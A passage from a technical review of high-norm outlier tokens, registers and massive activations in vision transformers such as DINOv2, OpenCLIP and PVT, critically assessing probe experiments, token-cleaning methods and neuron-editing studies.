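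All the PVT models except the smallest have two groups, like OpenCLIP-B. Model size alone therefore can't determine whether a network develops outliers, although it seems to matter within DINOv2. The families differ in training objective, data and length of training, so these comparisons can't separate the causes.

The results for registers also suggest that outliers matter less for classification than one might think. Adding registers raised the ImageNet accuracy of DINOv2 by 0.50 points at size S, 0.38 at B, 0.68 at L and 0.39 at G. The S and B models had no outliers to remove, yet they gained about as much as L and G. The gains apparently don't come only from removing outliers from the patch tokens.

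### Every model has a top 2%

The top-2% rule of Baxevanakis and colleagues does not depend on the scale of a model's norms. An absolute cutoff would have failed, because the value of 150 that suits DINOv2-G would make almost every token of DeiT-III-S an outlier. *SinkPruner* (2026), which proposes a method for discarding image tokens in multimodal language models, ranks tokens within each encoder for the same reason. The norm range of DINOv2 is far from that of CLIP, so an absolute threshold would need to be worked out again for each new encoder.

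But a percentile cutoff selects tokens even when none are unusual. If the norms of a model followed a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, the top 2% would start at about 54, only 8% above the mean. DINOv2-S has no separate group of long tokens, and its top 2% are the upper end of an ordinary distribution. The researchers know this and include the model as a contrast, but their tables still use the label "outlier" for those tokens.

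The opposite error is possible in a model that does have a separate group. In DINOv2-G the group contains 2.37% of the tokens, so a 2% cutoff fits well. With the same cutoff, if another model's group contained 1% of the tokens, half of the tokens labelled outliers would be ordinary. If it contained 10%, most of the real outliers would be labelled ordinary. Both errors make outliers and ordinary tokens look more alike than they are, so a weak probe result might only mean that the cutoff was in the wrong place.

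*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) compares registers with outliers in DINOv2, defining outliers as the top 2.37% of patch tokens by norm at layer 8. The original study measured that percentage at the final layer of ViT-g, a model whose outliers did not separate from the other tokens until about layer 15. Applying the same percentage at layer 8 always selects some "outliers", even if no tokens are separate from the rest. It is safer to plot the distribution first and look for outliers only if it has a gap.

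### The probes on four plain transformers

Baxevanakis and colleagues first retested whether outliers arise where patches resemble their neighbours. In DINOv2-G, they estimate that outliers are about 2.5 times as likely as ordinary tokens to come from these low-information areas. OpenCLIP-B and DeiT-III-M gave similar results, but DINOv2-S did not.

They then trained linear probes to predict the image's class, the patch's position and its pixels. For the class probe, they used 200,000 ImageNet images, each with at least one token above the cutoff.

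| Model | Tokens | ImageNet class correct | Position correct | Average distance from true position | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | ordinary | 50.0% | 45.48% | 0.67 | 337 |
| | top 2% | 68.3% | 7.60% | 7.41 | 926 |
| OpenCLIP-B | ordinary | 59.2% | 6.76% | 3.87 | 573 |
| | top 2% | 69.5% | 8.19% | 6.38 | 984 |
| DeiT-III-M | ordinary | 69.2% | 7.53% | 4.29 | 801 |
| | top 2% | 79.0% | 7.05% | 3.88 | 1,506 |
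| DINOv2-S | ordinary | 55.6% | 28.05% | 1.07 | 383 |
| | top 2% | 57.0% | 19.18% | 1.27 | 522 |

The class results are the most consistent in the table. In the first three models, classifying the image from a long token was about 10 to 18 points more accurate than from an ordinary one. In DINOv2-S the difference was 1.4 points, as one would expect if its top 2% of tokens are ordinary. The CLS token gave the highest accuracy in every model, including 81.6% in DINOv2-G and 75.8% in OpenCLIP-B. In DeiT-III-M the long tokens came within about two points of it.

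The gap of 18.3 points for DINOv2-G is much wider than the 3.2 points in the original study. The outliers' score barely changed (69.0% to 68.3%), so the wider gap comes from the ordinary tokens, which fell from 65.8% to 50.0%. Image size may be one reason, though nobody has tested this. The baselines for the position probe imply that Baxevanakis and colleagues ran DINOv2 on a grid of 37 by 37 patches, much finer than 16 by 16. Each patch then covers a smaller piece of the scene, so an ordinary token might hold less information about the whole image.

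The position results are more mixed than the paper's text suggests. The paper says that long tokens also do worse on the local tasks in the smaller models, and cites OpenCLIP-B as support. But in its table, the long tokens of OpenCLIP-B give the correct position more often than the ordinary ones, 8.19% against 6.76%. They do worse only on average distance, although the paper says it gives top-1 accuracy priority over distance. In DeiT-III-M, the long tokens have slightly lower accuracy but a smaller average distance.

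For OpenCLIP-B, the average distance of 6.38 is worse than the 5.35 a probe would get by always guessing the centre of the image. The probe is right more often than usual but very far off when it is wrong, so it has probably learned where long tokens tend to occur and guesses one of those places. The score would then depend partly on how the outliers are spread over the grid, and not only on what each token contains. This matters little for DINOv2-G, whose long tokens do much worse on both measures.

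The pixel errors are higher for the long tokens in all four models, which supports the claim of lost local information. But they are also 36% higher in DINOv2-S, which has no real outliers. The errors there may be higher because the long tokens belong to more detailed patches, which are harder to reconstruct.

### Swin and PVT

Swin and PVT are hierarchical transformers. They start with small patches and merge neighbouring tokens at several points, reducing the resolution as convolutional networks do. Swin computes attention only within small windows of the grid and shifts the windows between layers so that information can spread between them. PVT lets tokens attend over the whole image but shrinks the grid of keys and values to save computation.

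Neither architecture has a CLS token. Their classifiers average the final patch tokens, so the training loss depends directly on each one. One reason to distrust the last layer of an ordinary classifier is that the loss need not depend on its final patch tokens, and that reason does not apply here.

| Model | Tokens | ImageNet class correct | Position correct | Average distance from true position | Pixel error |
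|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-S | ordinary | 74.1% | 19.44% | 2.67 | 3,945 |
| | top 2% | 76.2% | 13.38% | 2.59 | 3,687 |
| PVT-b2 | ordinary | 69.3% | 37.84% | 1.21 | 3,826 |
| | top 2% | 63.5% | 100.00% | 0 | 5,132 |

In Swin-S the long tokens are slightly better at predicting the class, and they also reconstruct their pixels slightly better, which none of the plain transformers showed. In PVT-b2 they are worse at both. The link to uniform patches is weak in Swin-S and absent in PVT-b2, where the similarity between neighbours was close to zero for long and ordinary tokens alike. (The large pixel errors in both models are not surprising, because each final token stands for a region about 32 pixels wide.)

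PVT-b2's perfect position score is the strangest result, and Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute it to the architecture. PVT makes its patches with overlapping convolutions, both at the start and each time it lowers the resolution. Each MLP block also contains a 3 by 3 convolution, which keeps mixing spatial information between adjacent tokens. The researchers argue that these operations preserve a precise link between each token in the final 7 by 7 grid and its place in the image. They also varied the cutoff from the top 50% of norms to the top 2%. The position score rose as the cutoff became stricter, and they conclude that tokens with larger norms contain more positional information.

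The architecture could explain why PVT-b2 does well in general, but the ordinary tokens pass through the same convolutions and score only 37.84%. A simpler possibility is that the longest token is always in the same position, such as one corner of the 7 by 7 grid. Each of the 49 positions accounts for 2.04% of all tokens, so the top 2% would then come almost entirely from that corner. A probe could reach 100% with an average distance of zero by always predicting that corner. Loosening the cutoff would add tokens from other positions and lower the score, as the researchers observed.

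They do not report how the high-norm tokens of PVT-b2 are distributed over the grid, so this remains a conjecture. It is consistent with their finding that PVT's high norms are concentrated in small areas. If the conjecture is right, the location of the brightest spot in PVT-b2's norm map does not depend on the picture. Counting the outliers at each of the 49 positions would show whether it is right.

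### Norm maps of models without strong outliers

A model like DINOv2-S has no separate group of high-norm tokens in empty background, so its norm map might be a better guide to where the objects are.

The neighbour test is somewhat encouraging for DINOv2-S. Its high-norm patches resembled their neighbours less than ordinary patches did, the reverse of the result for DINOv2-G. High norms therefore tend to fall on patches that differ from their surroundings, such as the outline of a dog, but also gravel, foliage or the edge of a shadow. A norm map that responds to local detail will often pick out an object against a blurred or plain background, but it could fail completely in a cluttered scene.

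Two of the hierarchical models also look promising. Baxevanakis and colleagues report that the norm maps of PVT-b0, the smallest PVT, keep spatial structures that a viewer can recognise from the image. In Swin, the high norms cluster in "semantically coherent patches" instead of isolated spots. Both observations come from looking at example maps. A coherent region could be background, such as sky, and Baxevanakis and colleagues do not report how often it was the object. Among networks that replace attention altogether, *Norm or Direction?* finds high norms on the background in VMamba but on the foreground in MambaOut.

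DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, includes registers from the start. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, also developed high-norm patches in the background, and that registers removed them. However, a few entries of the tokens were still very large, which can reduce the contrast in a norm map. Suppose one entry equals 100 on every patch, and the remaining entries have a combined L2 norm of 30 on the object and 20 on the background. The token norms are then 104.4 and 102.0, so a 50% difference shrinks to about 2%.

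*FoRIS* (2026) shows norm maps of DINOv3-L next to ground-truth masks for blood vessels in the retina and roads in aerial photographs. High norms often followed the lighting or texture of the whole image rather than the thin structures in the mask. This is a hard test because a vessel may fill only a small part of a patch, and few people would call it the salient object. Still, the maps show that token norms can follow irrelevant features such as illumination in a model with registers.

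The same study is good evidence that DINOv3 locates objects by means other than token norms. *FoRIS* is a method for segmenting a new image when given one example image with a mask. Its first step scales every token to length 1, which removes the norms, yet it still reaches a mean overlap of 60.9% with the true masks on COCO-20i, a benchmark of everyday objects. On the retinal images, it reached 19.7% with tokens from the last layer and 33.4% with tokens from layer 19, so the last layer can be a poor choice even when only token directions are used.

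No published study appears to have scored the plain norm maps of DINO, DINOv2 with registers or DINOv3 against object masks using the top-patch test, the AUC or the norm share. The closest experiment used bounding boxes and was part of a study of a different kind of artefact.

### Grid patterns that a norm map can miss

*Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo et al., 2024) reports grid-like patterns in the tokens of small and base-sized models that have no extreme norms. Colouring each patch by its main principal components makes the patterns visible. They make the tokens harder to cluster into objects. They occur in DINOv2, DeiT-III, CLIP and EVA-02 (a model trained to reproduce CLIP's patch features), and weaker ones remain in DINOv2 with registers.

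Yang and colleagues attribute the patterns to the position embeddings. When they fed DINOv2 an input of zeros, so that only the position embeddings carried any signal, the output showed much the same pattern as it did for a real photograph. A version of DINOv2 trained without position embeddings did not produce the pattern. Across the frames of a video, the pattern stayed in roughly the same place while the scene changed.

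The second observation is the most convincing because it comes from removing the suspected cause. Still, position embeddings can't be sufficient to cause the artefacts, because DINO uses the same type as DINOv2, and the supplement to *Denoising Vision Transformers* reports very few visible artefacts in DINO or in masked autoencoders.

To remove the patterns, the method treats the output for an image $x$ as a sum of three parts:

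$$\mathrm{ViT}(x)\approx f(x)+g(E_{\mathrm{pos}})+h(x,E_{\mathrm{pos}})$$

Here $f$ is the content of the image, $g$ depends only on the position embeddings $E_{\mathrm{pos}}$, and $h$ is a remainder that depends on both. A single pass through the network can't separate them, so the researchers take 768 random crops of each image, some of them flipped. A dog's ear lands at a different grid position in each crop, but $g$ is the same at each grid position in every crop, so fitting all the crops together separates image content from $g$. This takes roughly two minutes per image, so they apply it to 10,000 images and train one extra transformer block to predict the cleaned tokens directly.

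Cleaning lowered the tokens' measured dependence on grid position from 0.44 to 0.22 in DINOv2 and from 0.34 to 0.06 in DeiT-III, but only from 0.11 to 0.08 in CLIP. The method is designed to produce this drop, so results on other tasks are better evidence. On VOC 2012, cleaning raised a linear segmentation model's score from 83.60 to 84.84 with DINOv2 and from 83.64 to 84.50 with the version that has registers. These gains are small, but they suggest that registers don't fully solve the problem.

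A smooth norm map doesn't guarantee clean tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues describe DINOv2-B's narrow, symmetric norm distribution as clean and stable, but Yang and colleagues found clear grid patterns in the same model. Both descriptions can be right, because a position-dependent vector can change a token's direction and leave its length almost the same.

### The norm as a way to find objects

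After the cleaning, Yang and colleagues unexpectedly saw that the objects of interest stood out with higher values in the tokens' norm maps. They tested this with LOST, but measured how prominent a patch is by its token norm instead of the correlations between keys that Siméoni and colleagues had used. The table shows the percentage of correct boxes before and after cleaning, for base-sized models.

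| Model | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 30.8 → 58.0 | 35.9 → 60.3 | 23.4 → 46.7 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 38.0 → 56.1 | 41.5 → 59.3 | 26.9 → 45.5 |

The large gains of 18 to 27 points are the best quantitative evidence that token norms can show where objects are in a vision transformer. Before cleaning, the norm seems much less reliable. DINOv2-B has no high-norm outliers, yet LOST found the object in fewer than a third of the VOC 2007 images when it relied on the norm. Adding registers raised this only to 38.0%.

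The first of several reasons for caution is that the researchers may have measured the original norms after the last LayerNorm. The paper defines the transformer's output as $\mathbf y = \mathrm{LN}(\mathbf z_L)$. If the norms come from this output, as the notation suggests, LayerNorm had already made them nearly equal. The low scores before cleaning would then be weak evidence about the norm map that Baxevanakis and colleagues draw, which uses the tokens from before that LayerNorm.

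The norms after cleaning are a new quantity because they come from the extra block, not the original model, and the cleaning itself could give them a new meaning. Each cleaned token is roughly an average of the vectors that the same spot received in many crops. If those vectors point the same way, the average is about as long as each of them, but if they point in different directions, it is shorter. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71. A dog's face probably gets a similar vector in most crops that contain it, whereas a patch of wall may get a different one each time. A high norm after cleaning would then mark places that the network represents consistently, which is a sensible clue to an object but not one available from the original norms. Yang and colleagues did not investigate why the objects emerge.

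The test also has two weaknesses. According to the supplement, the researchers tried different network outputs as the indicator for LOST and chose the norm after looking at example maps. They may have picked it because it worked well on cleaned tokens, which would bias the comparison towards the cleaned version. They also do not say which steps of LOST use the norm. If the norm only selects the starting patch and the similarity between tokens determines the rest of the box, then a correct box depends heavily on token directions.

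The paper also unfairly compares the 38.0% for DINOv2 with registers to the 55.4% in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* when it says that the public model falls short. The higher score came from a large model trained on ImageNet-22k, using keys instead of norms. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Comparing keys and norms on the same model would have been more useful, as would scoring a fixed map that is bright in the middle. The small DINO found 61.9% of the VOC 2007 objects with LOST's original rule, without using the norm or cleaning the tokens, which is slightly more than the best result in the table.

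## CLIP: a few neurons decide which patches get large norms

The probes and the neighbour test describe outliers after the network has produced them, so they can't show whether a patch of sky gets a large norm because it is plain or because of something that tends to go with plainness. Finding out requires changing the network's computation and checking whether the outliers move. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, by Nick Jiang and three colleagues, reports such an experiment, mainly on the base-sized OpenCLIP, an open version of OpenAI's CLIP.

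### One large entry can make a whole token long

Part of the explanation comes from research on language models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun and three colleagues looked at the individual entries of token vectors instead of the vectors' norms. In LLaMA2-7B, the tokens of a short text had about 40,000 entries at a given layer, and at most four of these were enormous. The largest was about 2,000, roughly 10,000 times the median size of 0.2. The paper loosely defines a massive activation as an entry that exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median or more. In this model, massive activations always occurred at the same two positions in the vector, whatever the text.

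An invented token with five entries shows what this does to a norm:

$$x=(3,\,-2,\,1,\,4,\,60),\qquad \|x\|=\sqrt{9+4+1+16+3600}=60.2$$

Without the last entry, the norm would be 5.5. Doubling the first four entries raises the full norm only to 61.0, and setting them to zero lowers it to 60.0, so the norm barely depends on those four entries. Squaring exaggerates the imbalance, because the last entry is 15 times as large as the next largest but contributes 225 times as much to the sum.

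Real tokens have many more ordinary entries, but one large entry can still outweigh them. If all 768 entries have size 1, the norm is 27.7. If one of them has size 100 instead, the norm rises to 103.8, and that entry accounts for 93% of the squared norm.

Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2. For an example image, each model had fewer than four in its second-to-last layer. They were always in the same entries of the vector, as in language models, but on different patches in different images. The large masked autoencoder had none. One of its entries was large on every token, which would raise all patch norms about equally, leaving no spikes in a norm map.

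The models evidently depend on these entries being large but make little use of their small variations from one input to the next. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four massive activations to zero cut the average score on five question-answering benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their average values over many texts left it at 68.94%. The large CLIP behaved similarly on ImageNet when Sun and colleagues edited its two largest entries at layer 13, where they first appear.

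The outlier tokens of DINOv2-G seem to share a large fixed component. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, measured them on 500 ImageNet images and found an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for ordinary tokens. The average angle was 3.1 degrees between two outliers in the same image and 72.8 degrees between all pairs of patch tokens. The average outliers of different images were only 5.5 degrees apart.

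### From the jump in norm to single neurons

Jiang and colleagues tracked the largest patch norm from block to block to find which part of the network produces these large values. In OpenCLIP, the largest norm jumps at the MLP block of layer 6, and the largest attention weight from the CLS token to any patch rises immediately afterwards.

MLP blocks process each token separately, so whatever gives a patch a large norm at layer 6 must already be in that patch's token. Earlier attention blocks may have brought it there from elsewhere in the image.

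The block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=b+\sum_n h_n(x)\,d_n$$

Here $h_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ in the block's hidden layer, $d_n$ is the learned vector that this neuron adds to the token, and $b$ is a constant. A base-sized model has 3,072 of these neurons in each layer. Neuron $n$ contributes a vector of length $|h_n(x)|\,\|d_n\|$, so a few very active neurons can give a token a large norm if their output vectors point in similar directions.

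The next step was to compare layer-6 activations on two patches from each of 1,000 ImageNet images, the one with the largest norm and a random ordinary one. Averaged over the images, activations on the ordinary patches were distributed fairly symmetrically. On the largest-norm patches, most neurons were near zero and fewer than ten were consistently very active. The activation maps of three of these neurons matched the norm map almost perfectly. Each was active on all the outliers in the image, wherever they were, so these neurons don't simply mark a fixed grid position.

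Some neurons in earlier layers already had the same pattern before any patch became long, and editing them changed the activations at layer 6 automatically. Jiang and colleagues therefore searched all layers up to layer 5. They counted every patch with a norm above 75 as an outlier and gave each neuron a score:

$$s_n=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{p\in H_i}h_n(p)$$

$H_i$ is the set of outlier patches in image $i$, and $M$ is the number of images. A neuron's score is its average activation on these patches. They kept the ten highest-scoring neurons and called them register neurons. For DINOv2-L, they raised the cutoff to 150, searched up to layer 17 and kept 45 neurons.

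This score ignores ordinary patches, so a neuron that is highly active everywhere would also score highly. A high score is therefore only a reason to suspect a neuron. The evidence that the chosen neurons matter comes from editing them.

### Moving an outlier to another patch

The edit changes activations while the network processes an image, leaving the pixels and weights unchanged. For each register neuron, it copies the neuron's highest activation on any token to a chosen target patch and sets the neuron to zero on every other token. If a neuron has activations of 0, 0.2, 9 and 0.1 on four patches and the target is the first, the new activations are 9, 0, 0 and 0. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

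Jiang and colleagues chose the target patches at random. In the last layer of OpenCLIP, the target patch had a very large norm and the CLS token attended strongly to it, while all other patches had low values on both measures. The same edit worked in DINOv2-L. The edit could also create several outliers at once, and the researchers arranged some in the shape of a heart.

Two controls used randomly selected neurons from the same layers. Moving those neurons' own highest activations to the target did not give it a large norm. Giving them the higher activations of the register neurons didn't either, so the effect depends on a neuron's output vector as well as the size of its activation. The output vectors of four register neurons from layer 5 had large weights in the same few entries, including 408 and 579, a pattern absent from the random neurons. This fits the finding that massive activations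 occupy fixed entries, since an active register neuron adds the same vector to any patch.

The location of a large norm therefore need not depend on what the patch depicts. Activating about ten neurons at a patch will make its token the longest in the image, whether the patch shows sky or the dog's face. In an unedited model, the tokens themselves determine the activations, and outliers tend to appear on uniform patches rather than at random. Even then, a large norm is direct evidence only that register neurons are active. Inferring that the patch shows an object requires separate evidence that those neurons respond to objects.

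Another experiment counts against reading the norm map as a map of importance. CLIP often misclassifies an object when someone writes the name of something else on it. Jiang and colleagues took about 1,000 such photographs, found the writing with text-recognition software, and moved the high-norm outliers onto it. The share of images misclassified because of the writing fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the writing with the average colour of its region gave almost the same result, 7.6%. The edit gave the text patches the largest norms while hiding their content from the classifier, so someone who used the norms to judge importance would have wrongly concluded that CLIP was relying on the text.

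### An added token to hold the large norm

Since the same edit can move the outliers anywhere, Jiang and colleagues also used it to move them outside the image, into an extra input token that starts as a vector of zeros. They call this token a test-time register because, unlike a trained register token, it can be added to a model that has already been trained. Starting with random values or the average of the patch tokens worked about as well as starting with zeros. One register was enough to clear the artefacts from DINOv2-L's attention maps.

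The patches then had no outliers, and the register had the large norm and received the attention instead. In DINOv2-L, a linear probe predicted the ImageNet class from the register with 84.5% accuracy, the same as from an original outlier. So the register seems to take over the outliers' information as well as their large norm.

The table compares the models with and without registers. The attention-mask rows show how well a mask made from the last layer's attention map matches the object.

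| Test | DINOv2-L | Trained registers | Test-time register | OpenCLIP | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Segmentation (ADE20k), mean overlap | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| Depth error (NYUv2) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 | 0.603 | 0.595 |
| Attention mask, mean overlap | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Attention mask, pixels correct | 87.6% | 91.4% | 87.6% | 76.0% | 74.2% |
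| LOST, VOC 2007 | 32.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% | 30.8% | 30.9% |
| LOST, VOC 2012 | 36.8% | 60.2% | 57.9% | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| LOST, COCO 20k | 25.4% | 42.3% | 41.9% | 23.4% | 23.6% |

Classification is practically unchanged. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy, where the model picks the class whose text description best matches the image, also stayed the same, at 71.3% for the base size and 76.4% for the large one. This is a stricter test than a linear probe, because a newly trained classifier could compensate for small shifts in the model's output.

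The LOST results for DINOv2-L are the most useful because the 21.6-point gain on VOC 2007 comes from a model with unchanged weights. Trained registers require a separately trained model, which may differ in other ways, so this gain is cleaner evidence that the outliers themselves were harming object discovery.

OpenCLIP gained next to nothing, probably because its value vectors already filter out most of the background noise. (Its three scores without a register are identical to the decimal to those that *Denoising Vision Transformers* gives for DINOv2-B, a different model. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and one of the two tables may contain an error.)

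An attention heatmap can evidently lose its distracting spots without matching the object much better. Jiang and colleagues compared attention masks with hand-drawn masks for 4,276 ImageNet images. For DINOv2-L, the mean overlap rose by only 0.6 points. OpenCLIP gained 5.3 points but classified fewer pixels correctly, and the model with trained registers had the worst overlap but the best pixel accuracy. Jiang and colleagues didn't score the norm maps this way.

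The method also worked in the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a chatbot that accepts pictures. Moving the activations of 100 of the encoder's roughly 100,000 neurons left the average score on eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2.

The method may need adjusting for other models. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects that it depends on architecture-specific settings and hand-picked layers. In SigLIP2, a newer image-text encoder with more severe outliers, a second group of outliers could remain after the first edit, so *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) applied the method again.

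### The model without any long tokens

The register still has a large norm, so these experiments don't show whether the network needs a large-norm token. Switching off the register neurons in the base-sized OpenCLIP removes the outliers but lowers its ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%, which at first suggests that the large norm is essential.

Jiang and colleagues then replaced the missing token with constants. For each attention head they averaged the register's key and value over 1,000 images, which gave two fixed vectors $k'$ and $v'$. They added these to the keys $K$ and values $V$ of the real tokens:

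$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\;k']}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

$Q$ contains the queries, and $d_h$ is the number of entries in each. With the register neurons still off, accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no layer contained high-norm outliers. For this task, OpenCLIP needs something to attend to, but it can be the same for every image and doesn't have to be a high-norm token. The large norm appears to be how the trained network happens to produce that constant. The researchers did not test the constants on tasks that depend on finer detail, so this result provides little evidence about those tasks.

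### Why the neurons exist and what activates them

A common explanation for why training produces such tokens is that the attention weights in a head must add up to one. When a query matches nothing in the image, its weight still has to go somewhere. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes how the surplus tends to collect on tokens with little information, such as background patches. Register neurons would then turn a patch into a suitable place for that surplus.

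Sun and colleagues tested a related idea in small GPT-2 language models. When they trained a model with a learned $k'$ and $v'$ for every head, it performed as well as a standard one and developed no massive activations. Fixing both vectors at zero did not prevent massive activations. A zero value vector already lets attention put surplus weight where it has no effect, so the models apparently also use the constant vector that attention picks up where it puts that weight. I'm not certain how far this carries over to images, but *DINOv3* reports that a training variant with gates on the value vectors removed the clear outliers, while generally raising the patch norms.

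*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* gives a different reason, which it calls lazy aggregation. Training usually supplies only a coarse description of the whole image, and attention can reach every patch, so the network uses irrelevant background patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image. On this account, the outliers form because of the global information they hold. The success of the constant vectors in OpenCLIP is some evidence against this, at least for classification, because constants contain no information about the image. But both causes could easily act together during training, and editing a finished model can't show which came first.

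Wang and colleagues explained the outliers' direction by approximating each layer of DINOv2-G as a matrix acting on a single token and multiplying the matrices together. Repeated multiplication tends to stretch a vector and turn it towards one dominant direction, which they calculated from the weights without any image. After layer 20, the calculated direction was very close to that of the real outliers. However, the same weights act on every patch, so the calculation doesn't explain why only about 2% of the patches become outliers.

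Jiang and colleagues' edit bypasses that problem by setting the activations directly. They also acknowledge that they studied only neurons, and that attention blocks or position embeddings may help create outliers. Outliers are known to correlate with similarity to neighbouring patches, but similarity can't be the complete trigger, since many patches in a large blue sky resemble their neighbours and few become outliers.

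*Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this for another network, the language model that processes image tokens in a chatbot. In ten of the 25 such systems it studied, image tokens developed massive activations inside the language model. The paper used the weights of the block responsible to calculate the input direction that produces the strongest response. When tokens reached that block, those about to develop massive activations had a median cosine similarity of 0.08 to 0.62 with this direction, depending on the model, while 99% of the others were below 0.05.

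Even before the language model began to process them, the future outliers were mostly among the tokens that shared least with the rest of the image. In one photograph, only one of two tokens from the same sky became massive. Changing each colour value by at most one step out of 255 was enough to create or remove massive activations in nine of the ten models, and the answers to yes/no questions stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts.

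These results exclude tokens that were already massive when they left the image encoder, so they don't explain CLIP's own outliers. They also seem to conflict with the neighbour test in DINOv2, where outliers came from patches that closely resembled their surroundings. The two findings may be compatible, because a patch can resemble its neighbours at the input and still have an unusual token many layers later. Checking this in OpenCLIP would require measuring the patch tokens just before the register neurons activate.

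## What high-norm tokens contain

A linear probe can predict the type of aircraft in an image from a single outlier token of DINOv2, which suggests that the token holds a summary of that image. But OpenCLIP classifies images equally well when constants replace its outliers, which suggests that they act as a fixed bias, nearly the same for every image. Work on the small DINOv2 raises a third possibility, that outliers contain background texture. Much of the recent evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which split a token into parts that a person can inspect one at a time.

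### Splitting a token into features

A single entry of a token seldom has a clear meaning of its own. A sparse autoencoder therefore learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each token $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}f(x)+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the vector that this feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises

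$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers usually look at the patches where a feature is most active and describe what they have in common. These descriptions can be badly wrong for features that are active on background. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found DINOv2 features that are active almost everywhere except on the animal in the picture, and only when there is an animal. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of these features was among the three most important for the classification. Someone who saw only the active patches would label such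 a feature "background", although it depends on an animal elsewhere in the image.

### Texture in the small DINOv2

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, by Neel Varma and three colleagues, applies this method to layer 8 of DINOv2-S, with and without registers. The researchers trained separate autoencoders on the registers, on the outliers (the patch tokens with the top 2.37% of norms), and on all tokens of each model. For each feature, they had Gemma 3, a language model that accepts images, describe the nine most active patches. It described the register features as high-level concepts and the outlier features mostly as background and texture. They conclude that outliers are a "texture sink", which keeps structural information from interfering with the other patches.

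They then tested how much the features matter by setting five features to zero, decoding what was left, and measuring how far this lowered the cosine similarity of the model's representations to the original ones.

| Tokens | Five most active features removed | Five least active removed |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| Outliers | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, standard model | 0.65% | 0.30% |
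| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

The paper's interpretation of the first column is that register features are about 150 times as important as outlier features. But removing the least active register features does almost the same damage, so the effect can't depend much on which features the researchers removed.

There are two likely reasons, depending on what "bottom five" means. Although the method section gives the loss above, according to a figure in the paper all the autoencoders were TopK models with exactly six active features per token. If the bottom five are the weakest of those six, four of them are also in the top five, so the two edits are nearly the same. If they come from the whole dictionary, most of them were already zero, and removing those changed nothing.

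The other reason is that the edit replaces each token with a decoded copy. For the specialised autoencoders, the copies had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the real tokens even before any feature was removed. The paper doesn't report a control that decodes the registers with all features in place, which would show how much of the 48% is reconstruction error.

When Varma and colleagues replaced one of the four registers with an average, the similarity fell by about 0.01, but when they replaced a second as well, it dropped abruptly to roughly 0.50. After that, the same five autoencoder features were the most active whatever the image showed. They infer that the registers have a shared capacity and that the model breaks down in the same way whenever an edit exceeds it. If they are right, the 48% is not evidence about semantic content, and the comparison with the outliers is much weaker.

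It also doesn't fit well with an earlier experiment. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* replaced all the registers after every layer with their averages over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy went from 81.9% to 81.7% in DINOv2-S, from 84.8% to 85.0% in the base model, and stayed at 87.0% in the giant model. Accuracy and similarity are different measures, but it would be surprising for a model to classify this well if losing two registers disrupted it so badly.

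The top 2.37% of tokens by norm may be ordinary tokens rather than outliers, since Baxevanakis and colleagues found no norm artefacts in the final layer of DINOv2-S. Ordinary tokens still describe their own patches, and the patches whose tokens have the highest norms could well show gravel or foliage. Editing about six such patches on a 16 by 16 grid would hardly disturb the others. A separate group of outliers could still exist at layer 8 and disappear later.

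The labels may also depend on which pictures Gemma 3 received. A register has no patch, and Varma and colleagues don't explain which picture they used for it. If Gemma 3 described whole photographs for registers and 14-pixel-wide squares for outliers, it would have found concepts in the first and textures in the second regardless of what the tokens contain. Varma and colleagues checked the labels by projecting the tokens into CLIP's space and report strong agreement, but they give no figure for it. *Into the Rabbit Hull* found hundreds of features that are active only on registers. These features responded to lighting, motion blur, lens effects and artistic style instead of objects.

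I'd give little weight for now to the idea that high-norm tokens store local texture. Varma and colleagues limit their results to layer 8 of the small model. In DINOv2-G, where the outliers form a clear group, outlier tokens give a worse reconstruction of their own patch's pixels than ordinary tokens do, which is hard to reconcile with that idea.

### Outliers that move when the crop shifts

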